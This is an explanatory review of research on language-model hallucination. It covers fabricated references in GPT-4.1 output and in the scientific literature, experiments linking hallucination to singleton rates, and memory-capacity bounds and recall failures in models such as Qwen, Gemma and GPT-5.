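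In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without search access, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Niimi gives the example of an invented reference on marketing that combined the names of real authors, part of a real title and a real journal.

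Niimi used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears in training text. Among the real papers, the generated details matched the true ones more closely as the logarithm of the citation count rose (a correlation of 0.75). Accuracy began to climb at around 90 citations and levelled off near 1,200. The model got titles and first authors right at lower counts than journals and page numbers, and it hardly learned publication years.

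A second comparison in the same study is weaker than it looks. Niimi split all 100 references at the median of 818 citations and scored each from 0 (invented) to 2 (correct). The more cited half averaged 1.25 and the less cited half 0.73. But the 17 invented papers have no citations, so they presumably all fell in the less cited half. Without them, that half would average about 1.09, and most of the gap would disappear.

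Missing facts probably don't explain the 17 invented references. Unlike a question about a stranger's birthday, a request for any five papers on a topic lets the model choose its answer, so it could have listed papers it had seen many times. The lower bound could account for a 17% rate only if about 17% of the references in the training text were to papers that appear nowhere else in it. Missing facts are even less likely to explain the errors in references to real papers, since a paper with several hundred citations has had its journal and year printed in several hundred reference lists.

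Some doubt remains because GPT-4.1's training text is private. It may leave out many journals that charge for access, and Niimi's request for recent papers favoured papers with little time to gather citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also describes evidence that models fabricate more on unfamiliar topics, where their training data is probably sparse. Finally, the bounds concern base models, whereas GPT-4.1 is a post-trained assistant that was told to supply five papers.

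Invented references have also reached the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against large bibliographic databases. Some references fail to match for ordinary reasons, such as formatting errors, so they counted only the excess over the failure rate from before language models became common. By August 2025 this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, three sites where researchers post papers before publication. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. By projecting the trend to the end of the year, they estimated that papers in these four collections would contain 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025.

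The problem grew quickly in computer science too. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three language processing conferences. The share with at least one hallucinated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that a scan of submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, found 50 with hallucinated citations that peer reviewers had not flagged.

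These percentages look compatible with a floor near zero, but they understate how often models invent references. Their denominators include references that people found themselves, and authors will have removed some inventions before posting. If models supplied 5% of the references on arXiv, for instance, an excess of 0.39% would mean about 8% of the models' references were inventions that nobody caught.

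The invented references in the audit also tend to list well-known researchers. Real researchers named on invented arXiv references had published 69% more papers than those named on comparable real references. So at least some inventions attach a nonexistent title to people whom the training text mentions often, much as in Niimi's marketing example.

An open model such as OLMo would allow a direct test. One could count the papers that appear only once in the references of its training text, have the base model generate references without search, and compare the share it invents with the singleton rate.

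## Do models hallucinate more when trained on more once-only facts?

Models answer questions about common facts better than questions about rare ones, but this correlation can't show whether missing facts cause hallucinations. Testing this requires an experiment that changes only how many facts are missing. Two groups have come close by building training sets with different singleton rates. Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that follow-up empirical work "largely corroborates" the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. Hallucination rose with the singleton rate in most of these experiments, but other things usually changed too.

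### Films from an artificial source

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound mainly on bigram models, which generate each item based only on the previous one. These models aren't useful as chatbots, but the experimenters can calculate their miscalibration because they also control the source of the training data.

They took 20,000 true statements from the film database IMDb. Each is a list of six entries, such as "Timothée Chalamet, Zendaya, Dune: Part Two, Denis Villeneuve, Science Fiction, 2024". They copied each statement a random number of times and drew 5,000 training examples from these copies. The trained model then generated 5,000 statements, and they counted any that was not among the 20,000 true ones as a hallucination.

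To vary the singleton rate, they drew the numbers of copies from Pareto distributions. A Pareto distribution can make all films about equally common or let a few dominate, depending on one parameter. When a few films dominate, they fill most of the sample, so few examples appear only once.

The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the singleton rate. In the latest version of the paper, published in 2026, it goes from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate goes from 0% to 100%. In an earlier version, the singleton rate only went up to 80%, where the reported hallucination rate was about 45%.

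These rates are well below the singleton rate, so they are compatible with the bound only if miscalibration is large. Miao and Kearns treat the sampling term as negligible, but with 5,000 examples and 99% confidence it is 8.8 points. At a singleton rate of 80%, the bound is then 71.2% minus miscalibration, so a measured rate of 45% requires miscalibration of at least 26 points. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration was higher when the singleton rate was higher, so the slope can be less than 1 without contradicting the theorem. But they used the bound as an approximation to guide the experiments, and did not set out to check whether every measured rate satisfied it.

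When the singleton rate is 80%, the simple prediction that the hallucination rate is close to the missing mass is 35 percentage points too high. About 80% of statements drawn from the source would name a film outside the sample, but the bigram model produced new statements only a little over half as often. The rest of its output repeated training examples.

### Why a bigram model invents films

A bigram model mixes up films that have an entry in common. By the time it has written "Science Fiction", it has no record of which film it was describing, so it may give *Dune: Part Two* the year of *Blade Runner*. This can happen even if the training text contains every fact in the source. Suppose the source has only these two films, they share only their genre, and the model trains on ten examples:

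| Copies of *Dune: Part Two* | Copies of *Blade Runner* | Missing mass | Singleton rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 0% | 10% | 18% |

Nothing is missing in either row. The second row has a singleton, but its hallucination rate is lower because one film dominates and the model usually picks the right year by default.

The same thing probably accounts for much of the slope in the Pareto experiments. Miao and Kearns also explain the effect this way. They say that when some films are much more common than others, their word pairs are too, and the model memorises those transitions more strongly. But the dominance of a few films also lowered the singleton rate, so the experiments can't separate the effect of fewer missing facts from the effect of fewer films to confuse.

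They also tried a Gaussian distribution, which makes most films about equally common. The singleton rate then stayed between about 70% and 90%, and its correlation with hallucination was much weaker. They had set the standard deviation to half the mean, so raising the mean multiplied every film's copies by about the same factor and hardly changed which films were likely to be drawn. A larger sample would have lowered the singleton rate without making any film much more common than the others. If all 20,000 films were equally common, 100,000 draws would contain each film five times on average, and the singleton rate would be 0.7%. The floor would vanish, but a bigram model would still confuse films of the same genre.

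Miao and Kearns report that n-gram models with longer contexts generally hallucinated less about films when other factors were the same. Das and Srivastava found the same pattern in their experiment with artificial biographies.

### Repeating some of the examples

In another experiment, Miao and Kearns deliberately raised miscalibration by counting some of the 5,000 training examples twice, so that the model favoured those films without learning about any new ones. This cut the hallucination rate by up to half, with the largest reductions where the singleton rate was high. They repeated different numbers of examples, starting with 312, about 6% of the total. Repeating those 312 already raised miscalibration sharply, and they report that repeating a small fraction of the data was enough to reduce hallucination significantly. These reductions are consistent with the theorem but don't follow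 from it, because miscalibration lowers only the lower bound on the hallucination rate.

The sharp rise in miscalibration is surprising, because counting 312 examples twice raises their share of the training data only from 6.2% to 11.7%. The pseudocode in the earlier version may explain it, since it describes the model's stored values as counts in one routine and as probabilities in the next. If the program added 1 to a probability instead of a count, the model would begin more than 99% of its statements with an actor from a repeated example. The experiment would then be closer to training on the 312 examples alone than to repeating 6% of the data.

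Repeating all 5,000 examples doubles every count, which leaves a bigram model's probabilities unchanged. The model therefore hallucinates exactly as often as before, even though, as with copied web pages, no fact now appears only once in the training data.

Miao and Kearns conclude that developers should reconsider removing duplicates so aggressively, and suggest reintroducing some during post-training. But their models generate statements without a prompt, so a model can hallucinate less by generating more statements about the repeated films. A chatbot asked about a particular film can't switch to another, and repeating other films in the training data adds no information about that one.

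### From n-grams to transformers

The earlier version includes a test on Gemini, Google's language model. Miao and Kearns generated a million nonsense statements about people meeting to discuss a secret message found in a cave. The names, numbers and codes were random, so Gemini could not have seen the statements before. They put over 1,000 of these statements into each prompt and had the model generate more. Over 100 rounds at each setting, hallucination rose as the singleton rate in the prompt went from 10% to 90%. With Gaussian frequencies, the singleton rate again stayed between 70% and 90%, and they found no relationship between it and hallucination.

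Gemini read these statements in its prompt and did not train on them, so the experiment is only an analogy for the theorem's setting. A model that reads a thousand random statements can continue by copying one or by making up another in the same style. Its choice may depend as much on the instructions as on the missing mass. Copying is also the more obvious continuation when a few statements fill most of the prompt.

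In the latest version, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two older transformers, T5 and GPT-2, on their own data. The timing of the repetition had opposite effects in the two architectures, so a developer couldn't assume that a repetition schedule that works in one would work in another.

Fine-tuning is also a different process from pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues, in a 2024 study cited by Uzunoglu and colleagues, found that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning and that their tendency to hallucinate grows linearly as they learn them. A fine-tuning set with more once-only facts usually contains more distinct facts, and therefore more facts that are new to the model. Hallucination could rise for that reason even if the missing mass had no effect.

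### Materials and DNA sequences

Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned much larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b, on two scientific tasks. In the materials task, the model receives a set of chemical elements, some desired properties, and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and must name the exact compound. In the genomics task, it must find the single edit to a 200-letter DNA sequence that produces specified changes in activity in three cell types.

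The training sets had singleton rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. Within each task and training stage, all the sets had the same number of examples, and the models saw each example once. The first stage trained the models to answer directly, and the second used worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 5.

However, their singleton rates measure how isolated the training examples are from one another, rather than how many facts appear only once. In the materials task, a singleton is a chemical system (a set of elements) that appears in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide belong to the same system, hydrogen and oxygen. A training set that contained each of them once would have a singleton rate of 0% by this definition but 100% if we counted compounds. In the genomics task, a sequence is a singleton if no other example overlaps with it on more than 150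 letters. How isolated the examples are need not match how much of the source is missing from the training set. Pretraining may also have included some of the older materials, so a system that appears once in the fine-tuning data may not be new to the model.

The main result concerns discoveries, which are correct answers absent from the training data. For materials, Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the models on compounds first recorded in the database after the training snapshot. The share of questions for which at least one of 16 answers from gpt-oss-20b was correct rose with the singleton rate:

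| Singleton rate | With the crystal structure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. The trend held in both tasks and both models. For gpt-oss-20b on materials, it also held at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

Discoveries say little about hallucination on their own, because a model can make more of both. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore also measured hallucination for gpt-oss-20b in the materials task, on three sets of questions. The table shows what happened as the singleton rate rose:

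| Questions about | New formulas | Discoveries | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials in the training set | More | None possible | More |
| Other materials from the same snapshot | More | More | More |
| Materials added to the database later | Steady at 98–99% of answers | More | Fewer |

The middle row fits the theory best. Its questions come from the same source as the training data, but the model did not see their answers, and both kinds of new answer became more common. The same increase would be expected if there is a frontier of plausible guesses, as Uzunoglu and colleagues propose.

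The errors in the first row need a different explanation, because the training set contained every correct answer. The model failed to store or retrieve answers it was trained on. These failures may have become more common because an isolated example has no similar examples to reinforce it.

In the last row, a higher singleton rate reduced hallucination. Nearly all of the model's answers were new formulas at every setting, so more singletons could only change how many of those formulas were right. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this result to a shift in the source: 72.3% of the later materials belong to chemical systems absent from the training data, and the mix of elements differs from the training data much more than in the middle row. The theorem doesn't cover a shifted source, and neither its lower bound nor the singleton rate would have predicted that hallucination would fall.

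### Calibration and diversity

According to the frontier theory, miscalibration should weaken the link between singletons and discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by running the second training stage for three or five passes over the same data instead of one. Calibration error then rose with the singleton rate, and discovery stayed roughly flat. Extra passes helped at low singleton rates, but a single pass worked best at high ones.

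This agrees with the theory, though ordinary overfitting would produce a similar pattern. A model that reads isolated examples several times may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. The calibration measure also differs from the theorem's. It compares the model's confidence in its answers with how often they are correct, so we can't subtract it from the singleton rate to get a lower bound. Uzunoglu and colleagues say their findings concern the relationship between singletons and discovery, not the numerical values of the bounds.

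They also checked whether the effect comes from diversity, since a training set with more singletons usually covers more chemical systems. They built sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 systems and varied the singleton rate from 0% to 40%. Discovery still increased with the singleton rate, so the number of systems can't be the whole explanation.

But under this control, the systems that appear more than once get more examples each as the singleton rate rises. At a singleton rate of 0%, each of the 5,000 systems has two examples. At 40%, 4,000 systems have one example each and the other 1,000 have six each. Learning more from those 1,000 systems could also help the model make discoveries.

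Another of their experiments suggests that the missing mass isn't the only mechanism. They trained gpt-oss-20b on a fixed set of materials together with DNA data whose singleton rate they varied. Materials discovery generally improved as the singleton rate of the DNA data rose, although not at every step. The benefit disappeared when the model trained on DNA data alone. The Good–Turing estimate for DNA sequences doesn't indicate how many materials are missing, so the benefit must have come from some other effect of varied training data.

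### Frequency effects when nothing is missing

How often a model saw something in training can cause errors even when the prompt contains the answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 pairs of fictional people. Each prompt contained biographies of both members of a pair, only one of whom fit the question. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it didn't help distinguish them. Before the test, the model was trained further on text that linked one person to the institution more often than it linked the other. A mirrored condition reversed the imbalance. Both conditions started from the same model and differed only in this exposure. The imbalance affected which person the model preferred, although the question was logically identical.

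This effect of frequency is causal and occurs even when no facts are missing, so a curve of errors against frequency, like those in the previous section, can combine several causes. The curve can also be almost flat. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on assigning codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical concepts. The correlation between a concept's frequency and how often models hallucinated a code for it was −0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. The frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and may differ from those in the models' training text. A simple correlation can also miss an effect that would be visible on a logarithmic scale. The result is therefore weak evidence against a role for once-only facts, but it shows that frequency in specialist documents may be a poor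 guide to a model's errors.

No published experiment appears to have pretrained a large language model at several singleton rates and compared its hallucination rate with the statistical lower bound at each rate. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) trained models from scratch on a database whose facts can all be looked up, which would suit such an experiment, but it studied the effect of model size. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) also trained transformers from scratch, the largest with about 33,000 parameters, on artificial facts to test the limits of memory.

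The slope of 0.5 from the film experiments can't fill this gap. At a singleton rate of 20%, it would suggest a hallucination rate of about 10%. But n-gram models with longer contexts hallucinated less on comparable data, so the slope depends on the model as well as the facts. Nobody has measured it for the kind of model people use.

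## Can limited memory cause errors about facts a model has seen?

The missing-mass bounds apply even to the memorising model described earlier, which stores every answer in its training text, so they guarantee errors only about facts that the text lacks. But a real network has a fixed number of parameters, and each can hold only limited information. If the text contains more arbitrary facts than the parameters can hold, the network must get some of them wrong, even if the text covers every fact it is asked about.

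### A floor with two parts

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, proved a lower bound that covers both causes. There are N possible questions, and chance picks the correct answer to each from K equally likely ones. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions and keeps at most B bits of information about them. It must then answer a question drawn at random from all N:

error rate ≥ (M/N) × δ\*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

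The first term covers the seen questions, and the second covers the unseen ones, on which the learner can only guess. B/M is the memory available per seen fact, and δ\*(r) is the smallest share of answers a learner can get wrong if it keeps r bits per fact.

The value of δ\* comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect storage. Storing one of K equally likely answers perfectly takes log₂ K bits, or 3.32 bits for ten answers. With M questions there are K^M possible lists of answers, but the memory has only 2^B states, so with too few bits each state must stand for many lists. If the learner may get a share D of the answers wrong, one state can serve every list that differs from its own in up to DM places. There are about 2^(M × [h(D) + D log₂(K − 1)]) of these. Here h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) accounts for the choice of which answers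 are wrong, and D log₂(K − 1) for what the correct ones are. Together the states must cover all the lists, which requires:

B/M ≥ log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

δ\*(B/M) is the smallest D that satisfies this inequality. Wang and colleagues also show that, when M is large, a learner can come as close to the bound as one likes.

Suppose there are ten possible answers and the learner has seen 90% of the facts. If it has 1.66 bits per fact, half of what it would need to store them perfectly, the smallest possible D is 26.2%.

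| Source of error | Calculation | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seen facts, stored imperfectly | 0.9 × 26.2% | 23.6% |
| Unseen facts | 0.1 × 90% | 9.0% |
| Floor | | 32.6% |

About 24 of the 33 points come from compression and 9 from unseen facts. These inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured B for a working chatbot.

The 26.2% figure also assumes an ideal code that compresses the whole list of answers together, and training may not find anything close to it. A simpler learner that stored half of the answers perfectly and guessed at the rest would get 45% of the seen facts wrong, and its overall error rate would be 49.5%.

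Even when memory is limited, training on more facts can lower the minimum overall error. Wang and colleagues calculate this minimum for 5,000 questions and a memory of 160 bits. As the number of seen facts rises from 50 to 5,000, the minimum error on seen facts rises from 1% to 83%, but the overall minimum falls from 89% to 83%. An ideal learner therefore makes slightly fewer errors overall by storing all 5,000 facts poorly than by storing 50 accurately.

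The bound also assumes that the learner has to answer. Otherwise, the simpler learner could avoid all errors by declining every question whose answer it had not stored. It would need to know which answers it had stored, but this knowledge does not count toward B, which covers only the answers and not the list of questions the learner has seen.

### Teaching invented facts to real models

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts, each linking a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The table shows how often the openly available model Qwen3-8B gave the wrong digit for names in its training set. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

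| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

The training set contained every answer, so missing facts can't explain any of these errors. The errors rose with the number of facts and fell with the size of the adapter, as the theory predicts. The number of independent facts mattered more than the number of questions. In another comparison, the error rate was 44.7% with 8,192 unrelated questions, but 9.1% when the same number of questions depended on only 820 underlying facts.

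However, the errors are too large for the theorem alone to explain. The inequality above also gives the minimum information an adapter must have stored to reach a given error rate. For rank 4, this is about 5,000 bits with 2,048 facts but only about 60 bits with 28,672. An adapter that can store 5,000 bits should still be able to do so when there are more facts to learn, and an ideal learner would then be wrong about 73% of the time instead of 88%. The adapters therefore had unused memory. Interference between facts, or brief training (20 readings of each fact), probably caused part of the error. Wang and colleagues treat rank as only a rough proxy for memory, and say that the results support the predicted pattern but not the exact curve.

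### Why limited memory can favour false beliefs over forgetting

Anxin Guo and Jingwei Li's *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* explains why training may lead a model with limited memory to accept falsehoods, rather than forget some facts and express uncertainty about them. In the paper's setting, a small random subset of a very large set of plausible statements is true, and the rest count as false. Training includes every true statement. The model must then give each statement a confidence between 0 and 1, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

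Guo and Li proved that the best use of a limited memory has a specific form when true statements are very rare. The model gives every fact the same confidence, x. It gives most falsehoods a confidence of zero, but it gives a fraction q of them exactly the same confidence as the facts. With b bits of memory per fact, this fraction is:

q = 2^(−b)

A doorman with a poor memory faces the same problem. If they can't memorise the guest list, they might memorise a short code derived from each name. They will then admit every guest, along with any stranger whose name produces a matching code. Longer codes let in fewer strangers, but the doorman has no reason to be less sure about those strangers than about the guests, because they can check only the code.

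With 5 bits of memory per fact, a model gives one falsehood in 32 the same confidence as a fact. If the theorem applied to birthdays, the model would be as confident in about 11 wrong dates per person as in the right one.

The value of x depends on how much weight the loss gives to facts and to falsehoods, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that x is high. If the two groups have equal total weight, the best x with 5 bits per fact is 97%. If every statement has the same weight and there are a million falsehoods for each fact, the best x is about 0.003%. In the second case, the model still can't distinguish the falsehoods from facts, but it isn't confident about either. These errors are therefore high-confidence hallucinations only when training gives the facts, as a group, enough weight.

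Setting a stricter threshold on this model's confidence doesn't help, because any threshold that excludes the accepted falsehoods excludes all the facts too. A model built to forget some facts can do better. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, proved that if a model accepts a share α of the facts, the share of falsehoods it accepts is at least:

2^(−(b + h(α))/α)

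With 5 bits of memory per fact, the lowest possible rate of false acceptances is one in 32 for a model that accepts every fact and one in 4,096 for a model that accepts half of them. Forgetting half of the facts could therefore reduce false acceptances by a factor of 128, but not to zero.

Guo and Li first tested their theorem on tiny transformers, which learned to tell 15,145 random 15-letter strings from all others. As predicted, the models gave some of the other strings confidences as high as those they gave the 15,145. In the main comparison, the learned confidence distributions used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same losses.

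They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers, and separately on 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic publisher prefixes, so the model couldn't identify them as false from the prefix alone. Across 12 runs, the model used 14% to 22% more information than the minimum. Results were similar for the random numbers and the ISBNs, so the model's prior knowledge of ISBNs didn't noticeably change the trade-off.

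In these tests, models judged statements, and their training included examples labelled as false. Pretraining has no such labels, and a chatbot usually has to produce an answer instead of judging one. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the theorem about memory than for its use in explaining what chatbots write.

### How the assumptions differ

| | Missing-mass bounds | Wang and colleagues | Guo and Li |
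|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Unlimited | B bits for all seen facts | b bits per fact |
| Facts absent from training | Cause the guaranteed errors | Add a separate term | None |
| Calibration | The bounds subtract miscalibration | Plays no role | Plays no role |
| Declining to answer | Allowed in the 2025 version | Not allowed in the main theorem | A low confidence counts as rejection |
| Weight of each fact | How often the source states it | Equal | Equal |
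| What the rate measures | Share of outputs or responses | Share of questions | Share of all falsehoods accepted |

The last row matters most when comparing the numbers. Accepting one falsehood in 32 doesn't mean hallucinating 3% of the time, because a model doesn't generate falsehoods at random, so we can't add that figure to a missing-mass lower bound. We can add Wang and colleagues' two terms together because both are shares of the same set of questions.

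Guo and Li deliberately make the unrealistic assumption that the training text contains every fact and the model treats everything else as false. They show that a model could still accept falsehoods under these conditions. Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by adding rules that make some unseen statements true because they follow from others. A model then has to use memory for the rules as well as the arbitrary facts. In their experiments with small transformers, adding more rules made the models accept more falsehoods about arbitrary facts, even though the number of training facts stayed the same. Larger models did better on both the rules and the arbitrary facts.

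### How much can real models store?

The limit matters in practice only if models reach it. Researchers estimate capacity by training models on random data, which has no patterns the models could use to compress it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used invented biographies. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random sequences and found that models stopped storing more information once they were full. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) also used random sequences, but showed the models some of them far more often than others.

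| Study | Training data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, trained until full | About 3.6 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Sequences with very unequal frequencies | 0.5–1 |

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. By this measure, a model with a trillion parameters has ample room for well-known facts. The birthdays of all eight billion living people would take about 70 billion of its 2 trillion bits, not counting the names.

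But models also have to learn everything else in their training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of the size of that text. Much of the text is repetitive or predictable, so it can be stored in less space, but the model still can't keep most of the details.

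A model may also have much less capacity for arbitrary facts than its total capacity. Guo and Li argue that grammar and other widely useful patterns reduce the training loss most, so a model learns them first and stores arbitrary facts in the remaining capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found a related effect when they mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. The capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when the model saw each fact 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 when it saw each fact 1,000 times. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, which shows that much of the loss came from how the model used its parameters rather than how many it had.

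Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies underestimated how capacity grows because those studies trained models too briefly and tuned their settings too little. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues showed one-layer models every fact up to 40,000 times and searched for the smallest model that could learn them all. The number of facts a model could learn grew exponentially with its width. But this result doesn't count the embedding table, which holds a separate row of parameters for each entity and relation. The table grew with the number of facts, so the experiments don't show that a model of fixed total size can store exponentially more facts. The largest set also had fewer than 50,000 facts, and few facts on the web appear 40,000 times.

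### Does the limit bind in practice?

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue the text in one task and answer a question about it in the other. They counted a fact as encoded if the model was usually right on at least one task. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts.

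For facts prominent enough to be in Wikipedia, storage limits matter a great deal in small models and very little in the largest. The strongest models still fail to recall many facts that they have encoded, which the next section covers. An encoding failure doesn't prove that memory ran out, because the fact may have been missing from the training data, as Calderon and colleagues note. This is less likely for Wikipedia facts, since Wikipedia is a standard source. But Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model on about seven times as much text as the smallest, so the fall from 85% to 23% may reflect more exposure to each fact as well as more room to store it.

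Large models still get obscure facts wrong. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested openly available models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Across 93 models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. When asked about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, even the largest could not reliably name both the person's field and one real piece of their work.

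Li also found that newer models were no better at recalling facts than older ones of the same size. On many reasoning tests, though, newer small models match older large ones. We would expect this difference if better training methods can't compress arbitrary facts. But developers usually train larger models on more text, so comparing models from 19 developers can't show how much of the larger models' improvement came from memory.

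### Rare facts and absent facts

Errors become more common as facts become rarer, and both causes predict this. A fact that seldom appears in the source is more likely to be missing from the training text, and if it is there, the model has had fewer chances to learn it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce a passage more often if it is repeated in training or the model is larger. Nguyen and colleagues found that models memorised random sequences roughly in order of frequency, so the rarest sequences were still missing when memory ran out.

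Two hypothetical models show how closely the effects of missing data and limited memory can match. The first retains everything in its training text, but that text is a random sample, so a fact that would appear n times on average is absent with probability e^(−n). The second model's text contains every fact exactly n times, but the model has only a 63% chance of retaining each mention. If these chances are independent, it retains no mention of a given fact with probability 0.37^n, which is about e^(−n).

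| Mentions, n | Errors from absence (first model) | Errors from poor storage (second model) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The curves are identical, although the first model fails only on facts it never saw and the second fails only on facts it did see. More varied text would help the first model, and a larger memory might help the second.

In practice, studies often have to measure popularity without access to the training text, which makes the two even harder to separate. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Across the 16 models in their main analysis, model size and the number of published works on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. They suggest that accuracy depends on the strength of a fact's signal, which grows with repetition, relative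 to interference from other facts, which shrinks as models get larger. But they concede that a topic with more published works also has more distinct facts, so their measure doesn't isolate repetition. It also doesn't show which works were in the training data.

The singleton rate has the same problem. A set of 10,000 training examples contains 10,000 distinct facts if each appears once, but only 1,000 if each appears ten times. In the first case, the estimated missing mass is much larger, but the model also has ten times as many facts to store and sees each one a tenth as often. In the experiments described earlier, hallucination could therefore rise with the singleton rate because of the larger missing mass or because the model fails to retain facts it has seen.

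Controlled data can separate errors caused by limited memory from errors caused by missing facts. Guo and Li describe an experiment in which Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. When asked about people who appeared four times in training, a model with 253 million parameters was right only about 40% of the time, and one with 7 million parameters made up almost all of its answers. Missing facts can't explain these errors, because all of these people were in the training data.

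For real text, one can keep the training data fixed and change only the size of the model. The missing mass then stays the same, so any improvement must come from how the model stores, retrieves or guesses facts. Li cites such a result from Kandpal and colleagues for BLOOM, a family of models trained on the same text. Accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 98% of the variation. Some of the smaller models' errors were therefore not due to missing facts. The largest model's remaining errors could have either cause, and distinguishing them would require checking which of the answers its training text contains.

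## How often does a model fail to recall a fact it has stored?

A model can store a fact and still get it wrong when asked about it. Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to separate these recall failures from failures to store a fact at all. By their definitions, GPT-5 has stored 95% of the facts in the test. But about a third of all the facts in the test are ones it has stored and can't reliably answer questions about unless it first generates intermediate text, which developers call thinking.

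### How WikiProfile tests storage and recall

One of the 2,150 facts is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The two storage tasks from the previous section use the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist". WikiProfile tests recall with four questions, given without this passage. The answer to two of them is the bassist, and the answer to the other two is the band. In each pair, one question is close to Wikipedia's wording and the other resembles what a user might type. Each of the four also has a multiple-choice version, which makes ten questions per fact, including the two storage tasks.

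Starting from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts and write questions about them. Automated checks dropped facts that were easy to guess or might change over time, and used Google searches to remove questions with more than one possible answer. Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI then answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without.

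A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. Refusals, irrelevant replies and partly correct answers don't count as gradable. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either storage task without thinking, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions without the passage. The table gives each outcome as a share of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
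|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

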